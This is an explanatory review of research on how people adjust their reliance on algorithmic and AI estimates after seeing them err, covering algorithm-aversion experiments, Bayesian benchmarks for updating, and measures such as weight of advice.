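# How people change their reliance on an AI estimate after learning it was wrong

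## What one wrong estimate should teach, and how the response is measured

A navigation app estimates that a drive will take 30 minutes, and it takes 50. The next morning, the driver has to decide how much to rely on the app's estimate for another trip. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study such decisions using forecasts of student success, speed-dating matches, river levels and crowd sizes. They disagree about whether people drop an algorithm too quickly after an error, judge it as they would a human with the same record, keep following it regardless, or attribute the error to luck.

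In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. They suggested that the driver would probably shrug this off, but that if a GPS had picked the detour, many drivers would hesitate to use it again in a similar situation. They called avoiding an algorithm in favour of a less accurate human "algorithm aversion", and proposed that seeing the algorithm err is an important cause. Whether the drivers in the example are making a mistake depends on facts it leaves out, such as how often the GPS and the driver are each right.

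Learning the true result after an estimate is called outcome feedback. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 participants to predict whether couples from speed-dating events would want a second date, then showed some of them what each couple had done. Many real estimates are never checked this way. For example, the owner of a house that never goes on the market will not find out how far off its online valuation was.

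Trust is what a person says or believes about the algorithm's quality. Reliance is how far the person's decision follows the algorithm, and compliance is following one particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws much the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust and reliance don't always match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, and that a person who distrusts a system may have to rely on it anyway. Researchers in this field use the terms loosely, though. Ahn and colleagues call their main measure "behavioral trust", but it measures reliance because it records what people did with the AI's prediction.

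### From expectation to revised use

Many researchers explain the reaction to an error with expectation-confirmation theory, also called expectation-disconfirmation theory. Its best-known version for computer systems is a 2004 model by Bhattacherjee and Premkumar, which is summarised in *An Integrated Temporal Model of Belief and Attitude Change*. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, applies the theory to algorithms. A person expects an algorithm to perform at a certain level, then uses it and sees how well it does. Disconfirmation is the gap between the two, whether the algorithm does better or worse than expected. This gap affects how satisfied the person is. The gap and the satisfaction together change what the person believes about the algorithm, which changes how much the person uses it next time.

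The same 20-minute miss can produce a large disconfirmation in a driver who expected near-perfect estimates and hardly any in one who expected rough guesses. Lankton, in *Examining two Expectation Disconfirmation Theory Models*, describes disconfirmation as a subjective comparison that the user makes after use. Researchers therefore have to ask users about it because they cannot infer it from the size of the error. In some of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to rate how the model had performed compared with their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better).

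The theory predicts which way belief will move after a disappointment, but not how far it should. Without a standard for how far belief should move, nobody can judge whether a reaction is excessive.

### How far one miss should move belief

People can use probability theory to calculate how much one wrong estimate should change their confidence in an algorithm, if they first estimate how often good and poor algorithms are wrong and how likely this one was to be good before the error.

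Suppose a good model hits 80% of the time and a poor one 50%, where a hit means landing within some agreed distance of the truth. Before any feedback, the driver thinks the app is 80% likely to be good. Then it misses. Good models miss 20% of the time and poor ones 50%, so a good model is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely to miss as a poor one. By Bayes' rule, the driver should multiply the prior odds by this likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 to 1 become 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. The fall from 80% to 62% is the benchmark update, the change in belief that probability theory prescribes for this error and this prior.

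A second miss multiplies the odds by 0.4 again and lowers the driver's confidence to about 39%. A hit multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so two hits slightly more than undo one miss. One miss followed by four hits leaves the driver at about 91%, more confident than at the start. The order makes no difference, so four hits followed by a miss also give 91%.

| What the driver has seen | Chance that the model is good | Expected hit rate on the next estimate |
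|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 74% |
| One miss | 62% | 68% |
| Two misses | 39% | 62% |
| Three misses | 20% | 56% |
| One miss, then four hits | 91% | 77% |
| One miss, read with a ratio of 0.1 | 29% | 59% |

The last row shows over-correction, which means lowering belief or reliance by more than the benchmark warrants. This driver treats the miss as though the likelihood ratio were 0.1 and ends up at 29%. A driver could get that ratio by believing that a good model misses only 5% of the time (0.05/0.5 = 0.1). Someone who believes that a good model never misses has a ratio of zero, so a single error convinces them that the model isn't good. In both cases the person calculates the update correctly but is wrong about how often a good model misses, so they need to learn about ordinary error rates more than about probability.

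Under-correction, the opposite fault, means lowering belief or reliance by less than the benchmark warrants. Blaming luck is one form of it. A driver who thinks an accident on the road would have fooled any app, good or poor, uses a ratio near 1. With a ratio of 0.9, the driver's belief that the app is good falls from 80% to 78%. A change this small is sometimes correct. If good models hit 55% of the time and poor ones 50%, the true ratio for a miss is 0.9, so one error should barely change the driver's belief.

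The benchmark is therefore only as good as its inputs. Sorting estimates into hits and misses also discards the size of the error. Suppose a good app is off by an hour on one trip in a hundred, and a poor app on one trip in ten. An hour's error then has a ratio of 0.1, and the fall to 29% that was an over-correction for an ordinary miss is exactly right for this one. An error that is much more likely to come from a poor forecaster than from a good one is called a diagnostic error. Anyone who claims that people over-reacted has to show that the error was not diagnostic.

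A lower opinion of the app also doesn't justify leaving it unless the driver has a better alternative. Suppose the driver's own guesses hit 60% of the time. The app's expected hit rate is 68% after one miss and 62% after two, so the driver should stay with it both times. The driver's own guesses become the better choice only after a third miss in a row, when the app's expected rate falls to 56%. The driver who over-corrects leaves after the first miss, having already lowered the app's expected rate to 59%. A driver whose own guesses hit 45% of the time should never switch to them, since even a model that is certainly poor hits 50%. The decision therefore depends on people's beliefs about their own accuracy as well as the app's, and a study that records only opinions of the algorithm cannot show whether leaving was sensible.

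### Three ways to record reliance

The simplest measure is a single choice between the algorithm and a human. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants play an admissions officer and forecast how well real business-school students had done compared with their classmates. In the first study, some participants began with 15 practice cases and saw the true results next to the model's forecasts, their own, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their bonus on ten more forecasts. Each estimate within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. Participants chose once for all ten forecasts and received no feedback between them.

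This choice has real money at stake, and the result is easy to read. But it has only two values, so a person's update is visible only if it changes which option they choose. If two drivers both correctly lower the hit rate they expect from the app from 74% to 68%, the one whose own guesses are right 60% of the time will stay with the app, and the one whose guesses are right 70% of the time will switch. An observer who saw only the choices might call the first driver complacent and the second averse to the app. A single choice also cannot show whether a person who left would have come back.

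Researchers can instead ask for a decision on every case. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work through ten items in each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. On each item the participant either answered or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer along with the AI's. Each person made 30 decisions in sequence, so a researcher can see whether they let the AI answer right after an error and whether they do so five items later.

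Each decision is still all or nothing. Biswas and colleagues themselves separate delegation, where the AI's answer stands, from consultation, where a person reviews the AI's output and then edits or discards it. A user who used to accept the AI's travel plans whole and now rewrites half of each one has changed a good deal, but a yes-or-no record cannot capture that change. Raees and Papangelis raise a further problem with designs in which people see the AI's recommendation before deciding. When a person's answer matches the AI's, the match alone does not show whether the AI had any influence, because the person may have given the same answer anyway.

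Weight of advice deals with both problems where the estimate is a number. The person makes a first estimate, sees the algorithm's, and gives a final one. Then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone values a house at 300,000, sees an algorithm's estimate of 400,000 and settles on 330,000. The weight of advice is the distance they moved towards the algorithm's estimate divided by the initial gap, which here is 30,000/100,000, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they split the difference, and 1 that they adopted it. The house then sells for 310,000. For the next house, the same person starts at 500,000, sees 600,000 and ends at 510,000, which is a weight of 0.1. Reliance has fallen by two thirds, but a yes-or-no measure might have recorded no change because the person moved towards the algorithm both times.

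Values outside that range also occur. A person who starts at 300,000, sees 400,000 and then goes down to 280,000 has a weight of −0.2, which Ahn and colleagues call contradicting the AI. Going past the advice, to 420,000, gives 1.2, which they call overshooting. About 12% of the values lay below 0 or above 1 in their groups without outcome feedback, and 28% did in the groups with feedback. The sign therefore matters, and studies treat it differently. Leffrang and colleagues put absolute values in the formula, so a person who moved 20,000 away from the advice scores +0.2, the same as someone who moved 20,000 towards it. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, also print the formula with absolute values, but they exclude scores below −1, which that formula cannot produce, so they presumably used the signed version.

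Weight of advice is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined; if they are nearly equal, a tiny revision gives a huge weight. Bogert and colleagues drop the equal cases and any weight above 2. Ahn and colleagues drop every case in which the first prediction was within 15 percentage points of the AI's. They had planned a 5-point cut-off and report similar results with either. But these exclusions remove the cases in which the person and the algorithm agreed. Schultze (2015) argues that advice can be useful even when it gets zero weight. A person whose estimate matches the advice may keep it and feel more confident in it, which weight of advice cannot measure.

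Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals, and found that they discounted advice both when it was very near their own estimate and when it was very far from it. If an algorithm's estimates are further from people's own after the error than before it, people may therefore give them less weight because of that difference rather than because of the error. Giving every group the same sequence of advice helps, but it does not control people's own first estimates.

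Average weights can hide differences in how people respond. In the studies that Himmelstein reanalysed, the weights cluster around three values because people tend to decline the advice, adopt it, or compromise somewhere in between. A mean of 0.3 can describe a group in which everybody moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or one in which three people in ten adopt it and the rest ignore it. A drop in the mean after an error could therefore come from a few people who stop using the advice while the others rely on it as much as before, which would be a different finding from everyone relying on it less.

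A study that records which source people choose and a study that records how much weight they give the advice can also reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports that preferring one source or the other does not predict whether or how people use its advice.

### Why belief needs its own measure

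Three drivers might all follow the app again the morning after it was wrong. The first didn't register the error. The second noticed it but blamed an accident on the road. The third lowered their estimate of the chance that the app is good from 80% to 62%, but still uses it because they have no better source. Only the third made the benchmark update, yet all three look identical on every measure of reliance described so far. Asking them how likely the next estimate is to be right would identify the third driver, but telling the first two apart requires also asking what went wrong.

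Questions about confidence are more informative when they come before the choice they are meant to explain. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the model and in their own estimates after they had chosen between the two. People who have just staked their bonus on one forecaster have some reason to rate it highly. Biswas and colleagues instead asked after every item how likely the AI was to be right on the next one, before participants decided whether to delegate it. Higher belief in the AI made delegation more likely, and higher self-confidence made it less likely when belief was held constant. Raising belief from 0 to 100% increased the log-odds of delegating by an estimated 1.92. On that estimate, a driver's correct update from 74% to 68% would lower the odds of delegating by only about a tenth, so an experimenter who recorded only choices would need a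 great many of them to detect it.

Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark from each participant's own answers. Before each task they asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right, and what if it turned out wrong. The further apart the two answers, the less firmly the participant holds the opening belief, and from the gap one can work out how many past observations that belief is worth. Call the number S and the opening belief p. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the benchmark belief is

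(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

With p at 70% and S at 10, one wrong answer should bring belief down to 7/11, or about 64%. This method is easier to apply than the two-model calculation because it needs no assumption about what good and poor models look like. But it depends on people answering the hypothetical questions sensibly, and many did not, so one version of the analysis set S to 10 for 216 of the 720 combinations of participant and task.

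People under-corrected relative to this benchmark, after successes as well as failures. They moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimate was 0.52 of the prescribed step, and other ways of handling the doubtful answers gave 0.47 to 0.49.

It is less clear how individual responses produce the average of one half, but not everybody goes half way every time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67% of the reported beliefs did not change at all from one item to the next. Among the reports that did change, the step was 0.95 of the benchmark. This does not show that people who learn do so almost perfectly, because selecting only the reports that changed is bound to raise the figure, as the researchers acknowledge.

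A report that stays at 70 after an error is ambiguous. The person's belief may not have changed, or it may have slipped to 68 and they didn't bother to move the slider. They may also think in round numbers, or be tired of the question by the twentieth time they answer it. For participants whose reports never moved in 30 items, the AI's results differed from their stated beliefs by about as much, on average, as for everyone else (0.443 against 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1). By the end of a task, their stated beliefs were off from the AI's true accuracy by 0.295, compared with 0.211 for participants whose reports had moved at least once.

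## The view that people abandon an algorithm too quickly

The best-known claim in this field is that people over-correct when an algorithm errs, lowering their trust in it by more than the evidence warrants. Dietvorst and colleagues hold that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake, and that they then bet on the human even when the human is the worse forecaster.

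The suspicion that people abandon algorithms too quickly predates the experiments on it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas beat human judges at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, say that experts met these findings with scepticism, and that anecdotes about such reactions became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them. Robyn Dawes, in a 1979 article on simple linear models, gave reasons for the scepticism that included the desire for perfect forecasts and the inability of algorithms to learn. Hillel Einhorn argued in 1986 for accepting some error in order to make less.

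A more specific explanation, from research on automated aids, is that people expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and so lose trust in them quickly after an error. For example, a driver who believes that a good app is almost never wrong may over-correct after one bad estimate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) traces this explanation to Dzindolet and colleagues (2002).

### Five studies in which the model beat the people

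Dietvorst and colleagues used two forecasting tasks. In the business-school task, participants played an admissions officer and saw facts such as each applicant's test scores, work experience and interview quality. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model from the same facts about hundreds of past students. In the airline task, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by how many air passengers departed from them in 2011. They knew how many major airports each state had and where it ranked on population, number of counties, income and travel spending.

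Four of the five studies compared people who had seen the model's results, the human's results, both, or neither before they chose which forecaster to bet on. In Study 2, everyone saw both.

| Study | Task | Model's rival | Participants | Average practice error, model and human | People who saw both, and how many saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business school | Own forecasts | 361 | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 61 of 90 |
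| 2 | Business school | Own forecasts | 206 | 22.6 and 29.1 percentiles | 165 of 206 |
| 3a | Airline | Own forecasts | 410 | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | 92 of 99 |
| 3b | Airline | Own forecasts | 1,036 | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | 232 of 257 |
| 4 | Business school | Another person's forecasts | 354 | 23.1 and 26.7 percentiles | 60 of 89 |

In total, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better on average error.

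The airline model made about half as much error as people did, but the business-school model was less impressive. If applicants' true percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing the 50th percentile every time gives an average error of 25. The business-school model's average error was about 23, only slightly better than that, and the participants did worse.

The studies also paid people differently. Studies 1 and 4 paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Study 2 divided people among three rules: that one, a dollar for landing within 20 percentiles, and a bonus that shrank as the average error grew. The airline studies had ten practice rounds instead of 15 and a single paid forecast, which earned a dollar if it was perfect and 15 cents less for every rank it was off. In every study, the model's forecasts would have earned more on average than people's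 own. The averages were $1.78 and $1.38 in Study 1, and 49 and 30 cents in Study 3b.

### How many people turned away from the model

In *An example data analysis*, Collins reran the analysis of Study 1 from the raw data and reproduced the published results. Of the people who had seen no results, 59 of 91 (65%) bet on the model, as did 57 of the 90 (63%) who had seen only their own results. The model drew bets from 23 of the 90 people (26%) who had seen only its results and 21 of the 90 (23%) who had seen both sets of results.

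People were therefore no more likely to use the model after seeing 15 rounds of their own mistakes, but a large share of them turned away from it after seeing 15 rounds of its smaller mistakes.

People did take some account of whether the model had outperformed them. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report for Study 1 imply that 19 of the 61 people who saw the model beat them (31%) chose it, compared with 2 of the 29 (7%) who saw themselves do at least as well. Betting on themselves was reasonable for those 29, given what they had seen, but it is harder to defend for the 42 who did so after watching the model win. Even among people who saw the model win, the share who chose it was less than half the 64% among people who had never seen its results.

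The effect was much smaller in the airline task. In Study 1, the gap between people who never saw the model's results and people who saw both forecasters was 41 percentage points. The same gap, calculated from the published statistics and group sizes, was at most 13 points in Study 3a, 16 in Study 3b and 24 in Study 4. So the effect was smallest where the model's lead was largest and easiest to see. Among people who had seen the model win, the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a (p = 0.11), but it was in the other three studies.

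Still, even a smaller drop is surprising in people who had just watched a model make half as much error as they did. In the airline studies, about nine in ten of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. If they had bet on the forecaster with the better record, more of them should have chosen the model than in the control group, but fewer did.

In Study 2, people whose pay rule counted any forecast within 20 percentiles as a success chose the model less often than people under the other two rules. They were about as confident in the model (2.84 against 2.73 on a five-point scale) but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67), because the easier target made their own forecasts look good enough.

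### Whether confidence had simply started too high

People who start out too confident in a forecaster should lose confidence as they learn from its errors. The ratings in Study 1 fit this pattern well. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot), people in the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. Among people who had seen both forecasters, the ratings were 2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves. Confidence in the model started higher and fell to about the level of people's confidence in themselves, which barely changed.

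In the airline task in Study 3b, participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own had less confidence in the model than the control group did, but still more than they had in themselves. They rated the model at 3.36 and themselves at 2.90, compared with 3.75 and 2.92 in the control group.

A confidence rating has no correct value, so it cannot show whether people lost too much confidence in the algorithm. But Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants for estimates that can be checked against the forecasters' actual performance.

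| What participants estimated | Control group | Saw only this forecaster's results | Saw both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: model within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Study 1: self within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 32% | 14% |
| Study 3b: states the model would rank perfectly, of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Study 3b: states they would rank perfectly, of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
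| Study 3b: model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Study 3b: own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The first four rows support the objection. People who had seen nothing expected the model to come within five percentiles almost half the time, but it did so about 18% of the time. Those who had watched it 15 times lowered their estimate but still overestimated the model on this question, even after seeing it err. The answers about perfect rankings are more striking, because people who saw the model's results expected half as many perfect rankings from it as the control group did, and people who saw their own results also halved what they expected of themselves.

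But a large fall from a high start could still hide a difference in how readily people give up a belief. The formula Biswas and colleagues used, in which S is the number of past observations an initial belief is worth, allows a rough check. If participants in Study 1 saw 15 outcomes at the actual success rates, the averages fit an S of about 9 for beliefs about the model and about 20 for beliefs about oneself, so beliefs about the model changed roughly twice as easily even after allowing for their higher start. For the perfect rankings in Study 3b, the same calculation gives about 6 and 8, only a small difference. These numbers come from averages over different groups, and answers varied widely within each group, so they are weak evidence. They do suggest that the asymmetry in belief, like the asymmetry in choice, was stronger in the business-school task.

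The last two rows of the table suggest the opposite of the first four. In Study 3b, the control group estimated the model's average error at 5.1 ranks, which was close to the truth. People who had seen both forecasters estimated 6.5, which was less accurate, although they judged their own error almost exactly right. They seem to have over-corrected for the model alone. This did not happen in Study 3a, where the control group estimated 7.5 ranks and people who had seen both forecasters estimated 6.1, closer to the true 4.3.

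Much of the fall in confidence, perhaps most of it, happened because people started out too confident in the model. Whether they ended up underestimating it depends on which question they were answering.

### Why the choices are harder to excuse

Dietvorst and colleagues reply that most people bet on the model only when they were more confident in it than in the human. When they were equally confident in both, most bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model's results. This cost them money, because the model was the better forecaster in every study. The argument doesn't depend on how far confidence fell.

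The estimates in Study 1 are stronger evidence for the same point. People who had seen both forecasters thought, on average, that the model would land within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they would do so 32% of the time. The bonus rewarded that level of accuracy, yet 77% of them chose to tie it to their own forecasts. They still rated the model higher on average, even though they gave these estimates after choosing, when they had a reason to favor the forecaster they had picked.

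In Study 3b, the researchers looked only at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of those who had not seen its results, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. People who bet against the model after seeing it err, while still thinking it more likely to make a perfect forecast, were not just correcting an inflated opinion of it.

People abandon an algorithm partly because they are attached to their own judgement, which has little to do with algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that people also routinely give too little weight to advice from other people, so asking them to choose between themselves and a model cannot separate distrust of the model from excessive trust in themselves. A five-point scale also hides small differences, and people who give the model and themselves the same rating may still lean towards their own forecasts.

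Study 4 deals with part of this problem. Each participant was paired with someone from Study 1, saw the results that person had seen, and chose between the model's forecasts and that person's. People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, but seeing its results still made them less willing to bet on it, and self-regard cannot explain that effect.

The fact that participants were judging their own forecasts may, however, explain part of the difference in confidence. In those studies, seeing the human's results did not significantly lower confidence in the human, but it did in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. People who saw only the stranger's results rated the stranger at 2.79, against 3.11 in the control group. This drop of 0.32 compares with 0.44 for the model. The gap was wider when people saw both records side by side, with drops of 0.14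 for the stranger and 0.43 for the model. Study 4 therefore still supports the claim that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms, but the differences are smaller than in the studies that used people's own forecasts.

Confidence doesn't fully account for how seeing the model's results affected people's choices. Among people who were less confident in the model than in the human, those who had seen its results were even less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues offer two possible reasons, though their data don't distinguish between them. A confidence rating may mean less when the person has never seen the model perform, or it may fail to capture how much people dislike a model they have seen err.

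### Why an algorithm's errors might weigh more

The expectation-of-perfection explanation predicts that people expect much more of machines than of humans and are therefore more disappointed when machines fail. In Study 3b, the control group had unrealistic expectations of both the model and themselves. They expected the model to rank 30 of 50 states perfectly, and they expected to rank nearly 17 perfectly themselves, though they had never tried the task. The model fell short by 24 states and people by 14 or 15. However, the expectation for people was more than seven times what they achieved, compared with about five times for the model. Which shortfall was more disappointing therefore depends on whether people think in differences or in ratios.

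In Study 3a, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how the model had performed compared with their expectations. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.99 among people who had seen only the model's results, 3.11 among those who had seen both forecasters, and 3.12 in the control group. If people were rejecting the model because they had expected it to be perfect, those who saw it err should have rated it well below the middle of the scale. Their ratings were close to the middle, but they gave them after making their choice and their paid forecast, when any disappointment may have faded.

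In Study 3b, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect. This counts against another idea about perfection, that people want an exactly right answer and think a human is more likely to give one. Dietvorst later returned to a version of this idea with Soaham Bharti. As Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes their research, people may not dislike algorithms as such but may accept a higher chance of very bad human forecasts to get a higher chance of very good ones. That could explain some preferences for human forecasters, but it doesn't fit well with people betting on themselves while rating the model more likely to be exactly right.

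People may also interpret an algorithm's errors differently from a human's. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested that if people assume an algorithm follows simple, fixed rules, they may take an error as proof that the rules are bad. A human's error allows for more charitable explanations, and the human might do better next time. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently.

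This would make the preference for humans reasonable if the humans had improved, but there is little sign that they did. In Study 1, people's average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice rounds, for the group that saw both forecasters, and 26.6 in the paid rounds. In Study 3b it was 8.3 ranks both times. The paid-round figures cover all participants, including those who had not practised, so the comparison isn't a clean test of learning. Participants also received no feedback between paid forecasts, so they could not learn from their mistakes after making their choice.

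### What the studies cannot show about a single error

Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 outcomes before the researchers recorded a single decision, so the results don't show how people react to one wrong estimate. The large drop in Study 1 might have built up steadily, or one terrible forecast might have caused most of it. The design also doesn't show whether a participant gave up on the model after the second applicant or kept an open mind until the fifteenth.

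The control group saw no outcomes, so comparing it with people who saw the model's results measures the effect of the whole record, including the good forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to the errors, which is plausible, and say that people would presumably choose a model they had seen get everything right. But they didn't include a group that saw a perfect model, or one that saw a more accurate model in the same task. Someone who sees a forecaster miss by 23 percentiles on average learns both that the forecaster makes mistakes and that success in business school is hard to predict.

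The human's errors were also larger than the model's on average, by 15 to 29% in the business-school studies and by 90 to 97% in the airline studies, so the two did not make "the same mistake". In one way this makes the result stronger, since people lost more confidence in the model than in the human even though the model's errors were smaller. But how people react to the same mistake still has to be inferred. To test it directly, an experimenter would have to show people identical errors and vary only who made them.

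Seeing the model err doesn't fully explain people's choices, even within these five studies. In Study 1, 32 of the 91 people in the control group bet on themselves without having seen the model perform, and 44 of the 180 who had seen it err still chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues take this as a sign that aversion has other important causes that they did not uncover.

### How a finding about errors became a general dislike

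Researchers often cite the paper for something it did not find. Logg and colleagues complain that others treat it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general. They give the example of Prahl and Van Swol (2017), who cited it for the claim that "humans are trusted more than computers". But people in the control groups, who had not seen any results, chose the model more often than the human.

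The original paper's wording contributes to the confusion over what "algorithm aversion" means. Its abstract uses the term for the general habit of choosing a human over a more accurate algorithm, and gives seeing errors as a cause. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on letting people adjust a model's forecasts, defines it as failing to use algorithms after learning that they are imperfect. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) adds a comparison with humans, defining aversion as when people trust and use algorithms less after seeing them err than they do humans after seeing humans err.

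Others define the term more broadly. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* reports that some scholars apply it only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any fundamental disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" of human and algorithmic failure as one of several causes, along with the wish for control and moral qualms. A study can therefore find "algorithm aversion" without anyone having seen an algorithm make a mistake, and such a study is not evidence for or against the view that people over-react to errors.

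Dietvorst and colleagues directly replicated their own Study 3a with about two and a half times as many people, because similar studies before it had given weaker results. This replication, Study 3b, found the effect again. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, who were not on the original team, report a direct replication of "an influential study" that they do not name in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, in which errors that anyone could spot seem to have contributed to the aversion.

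## The view that people judge humans and algorithms alike by their results

Some researchers think that people's reliance on an adviser depends very little on whether it is a human or an algorithm. On their view, people hold a fund manager and a piece of software to the same standard, which is how good their recent results have been. People may still overreact to bad results. An investor who drops a good algorithm after one bad quarter is making a mistake, but the same investor would have dropped a good human manager too.

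The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues cannot settle whether people judge humans and algorithms alike by their results, because the model and the humans in them made different errors. In a direct test, the experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups and shows both the same estimates and outcomes, but tells one group that a human made the estimates and the other that an algorithm did. Any reliable difference in how the groups react then comes from the label.

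### What identical errors can show

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) uses an economic model to separate two ways a label can matter. People may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike using algorithms however able they are. An evaluator in the model approves a piece of work only if its expected quality is at least as great as this dislike. With better information about the work, the evaluator has less need to guess its quality, so the belief matters less, but the dislike does not change.

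Antoniou then asked participants to mark five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect. Some participants read that economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not favour the answers labelled as human. However, the experiment tested only the effect of the label, not what people do after learning that a source was wrong.

The test is harder to interpret after errors, because someone who holds both sources to the same standard can still lose more confidence in one than in the other after an identical error. Suppose a person expects an algorithm to be right 90% of the time and a human 70% of the time, and holds each belief as firmly as if it were based on ten past observations. Under the formula that Biswas and colleagues used, one wrong answer should lower the first belief to 9/11, or 82%, and the second to 7/11, or 64%. Confidence in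 the algorithm falls by eight points and confidence in the human by six, but the person should still prefer the algorithm.

Experimenters need to measure reliance on both humans and algorithms before and after the error. Reporting only the drops in reliance would lead them to conclude that people are harsher on algorithms, while the final levels alone would lead them to conclude that people like algorithms better.

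### Investors who followed the returns

The main evidence for equal treatment comes from finance. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults play investors who could tie their pay to the results of either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about whether the human or the algorithm earned them. After seeing errors, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human, contrary to what Dietvorst and colleagues would predict.

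Germann and Merkle found that these participants treated the human and the algorithm equally but could not separate skill from luck, which slowed their move to the algorithm. For example, if an algorithm out-earns a human manager in 60% of periods, an investor who always picks whichever did better last time will hold the algorithm in only about 60% of periods, when holding it throughout would be better. An observer might call the other 40% of choices algorithm aversion, but the investor would make the same choices if the human and the algorithm swapped labels.

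The results of a second finance experiment are less clear than its conclusion suggests. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) compared the adoption of investment advice from a human expert and from an algorithm that gave no explanations. Adoption started at 56% for the human and 57.7% for the algorithm. The algorithm's lead had grown to about 16 percentage points on day 7, when the advice failed. Adoption then fell to 56% for the human and 54% for the algorithm.

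The paper reports no algorithm aversion, and the levels at the start and end support that. Yet on these figures, the algorithm lost about 18 points more than the human after the failure. Participants may have punished the algorithm more, or the failure may have erased whatever each adviser had gained, which was more for the algorithm. The participants also came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and the paper notes that workers there may be more at ease with technology than most people.

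People can treat humans and algorithms equally on average even when few individuals do. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, participants invested with human and algorithmic fund managers whose returns followed nearly identical sequences. On average, they invested about as much with one kind as with the other (p = 0.64). But individuals varied widely. The label mattered to many of them, and because roughly as many leaned towards the algorithms as away from them, these preferences cancelled out in the average. Those who expected more of the algorithms also gave less weight to results in which an algorithm fell short.

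### Where the same mistake cost the algorithm more

The best evidence against equal treatment comes from Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017). As Renier and colleagues describe the study, participants used charts and data to make 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as the average length of a surgical procedure, and earned more for accurate forecasts. Each participant received advice from either a computer or a human. The advice was good for the first five forecasts and far from the truth on the sixth.

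Prahl and Van Swol found that people did not generally use advice from a human more than advice from a computer. After receiving bad advice, however, people advised by the computer reduced their use of advice more than people advised by the human. The study measured reliance before and after the same mistake, so a general preference for humans cannot explain the result.

Higher expectations might still explain the stronger reaction, because two people can follow advice equally closely while holding different beliefs about it. Someone who thinks a computer's large error must come from a fault in the program that will still be there next time has a reason to react more strongly.

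The experiment became the first of three studies in Prahl's doctoral dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine* (2018). Across them, Prahl reports that people were less happy to get advice from automation than from a human, rated it lower in quality, and judged it more harshly after bad advice. These effects were stronger when the automated adviser had replaced a human one.

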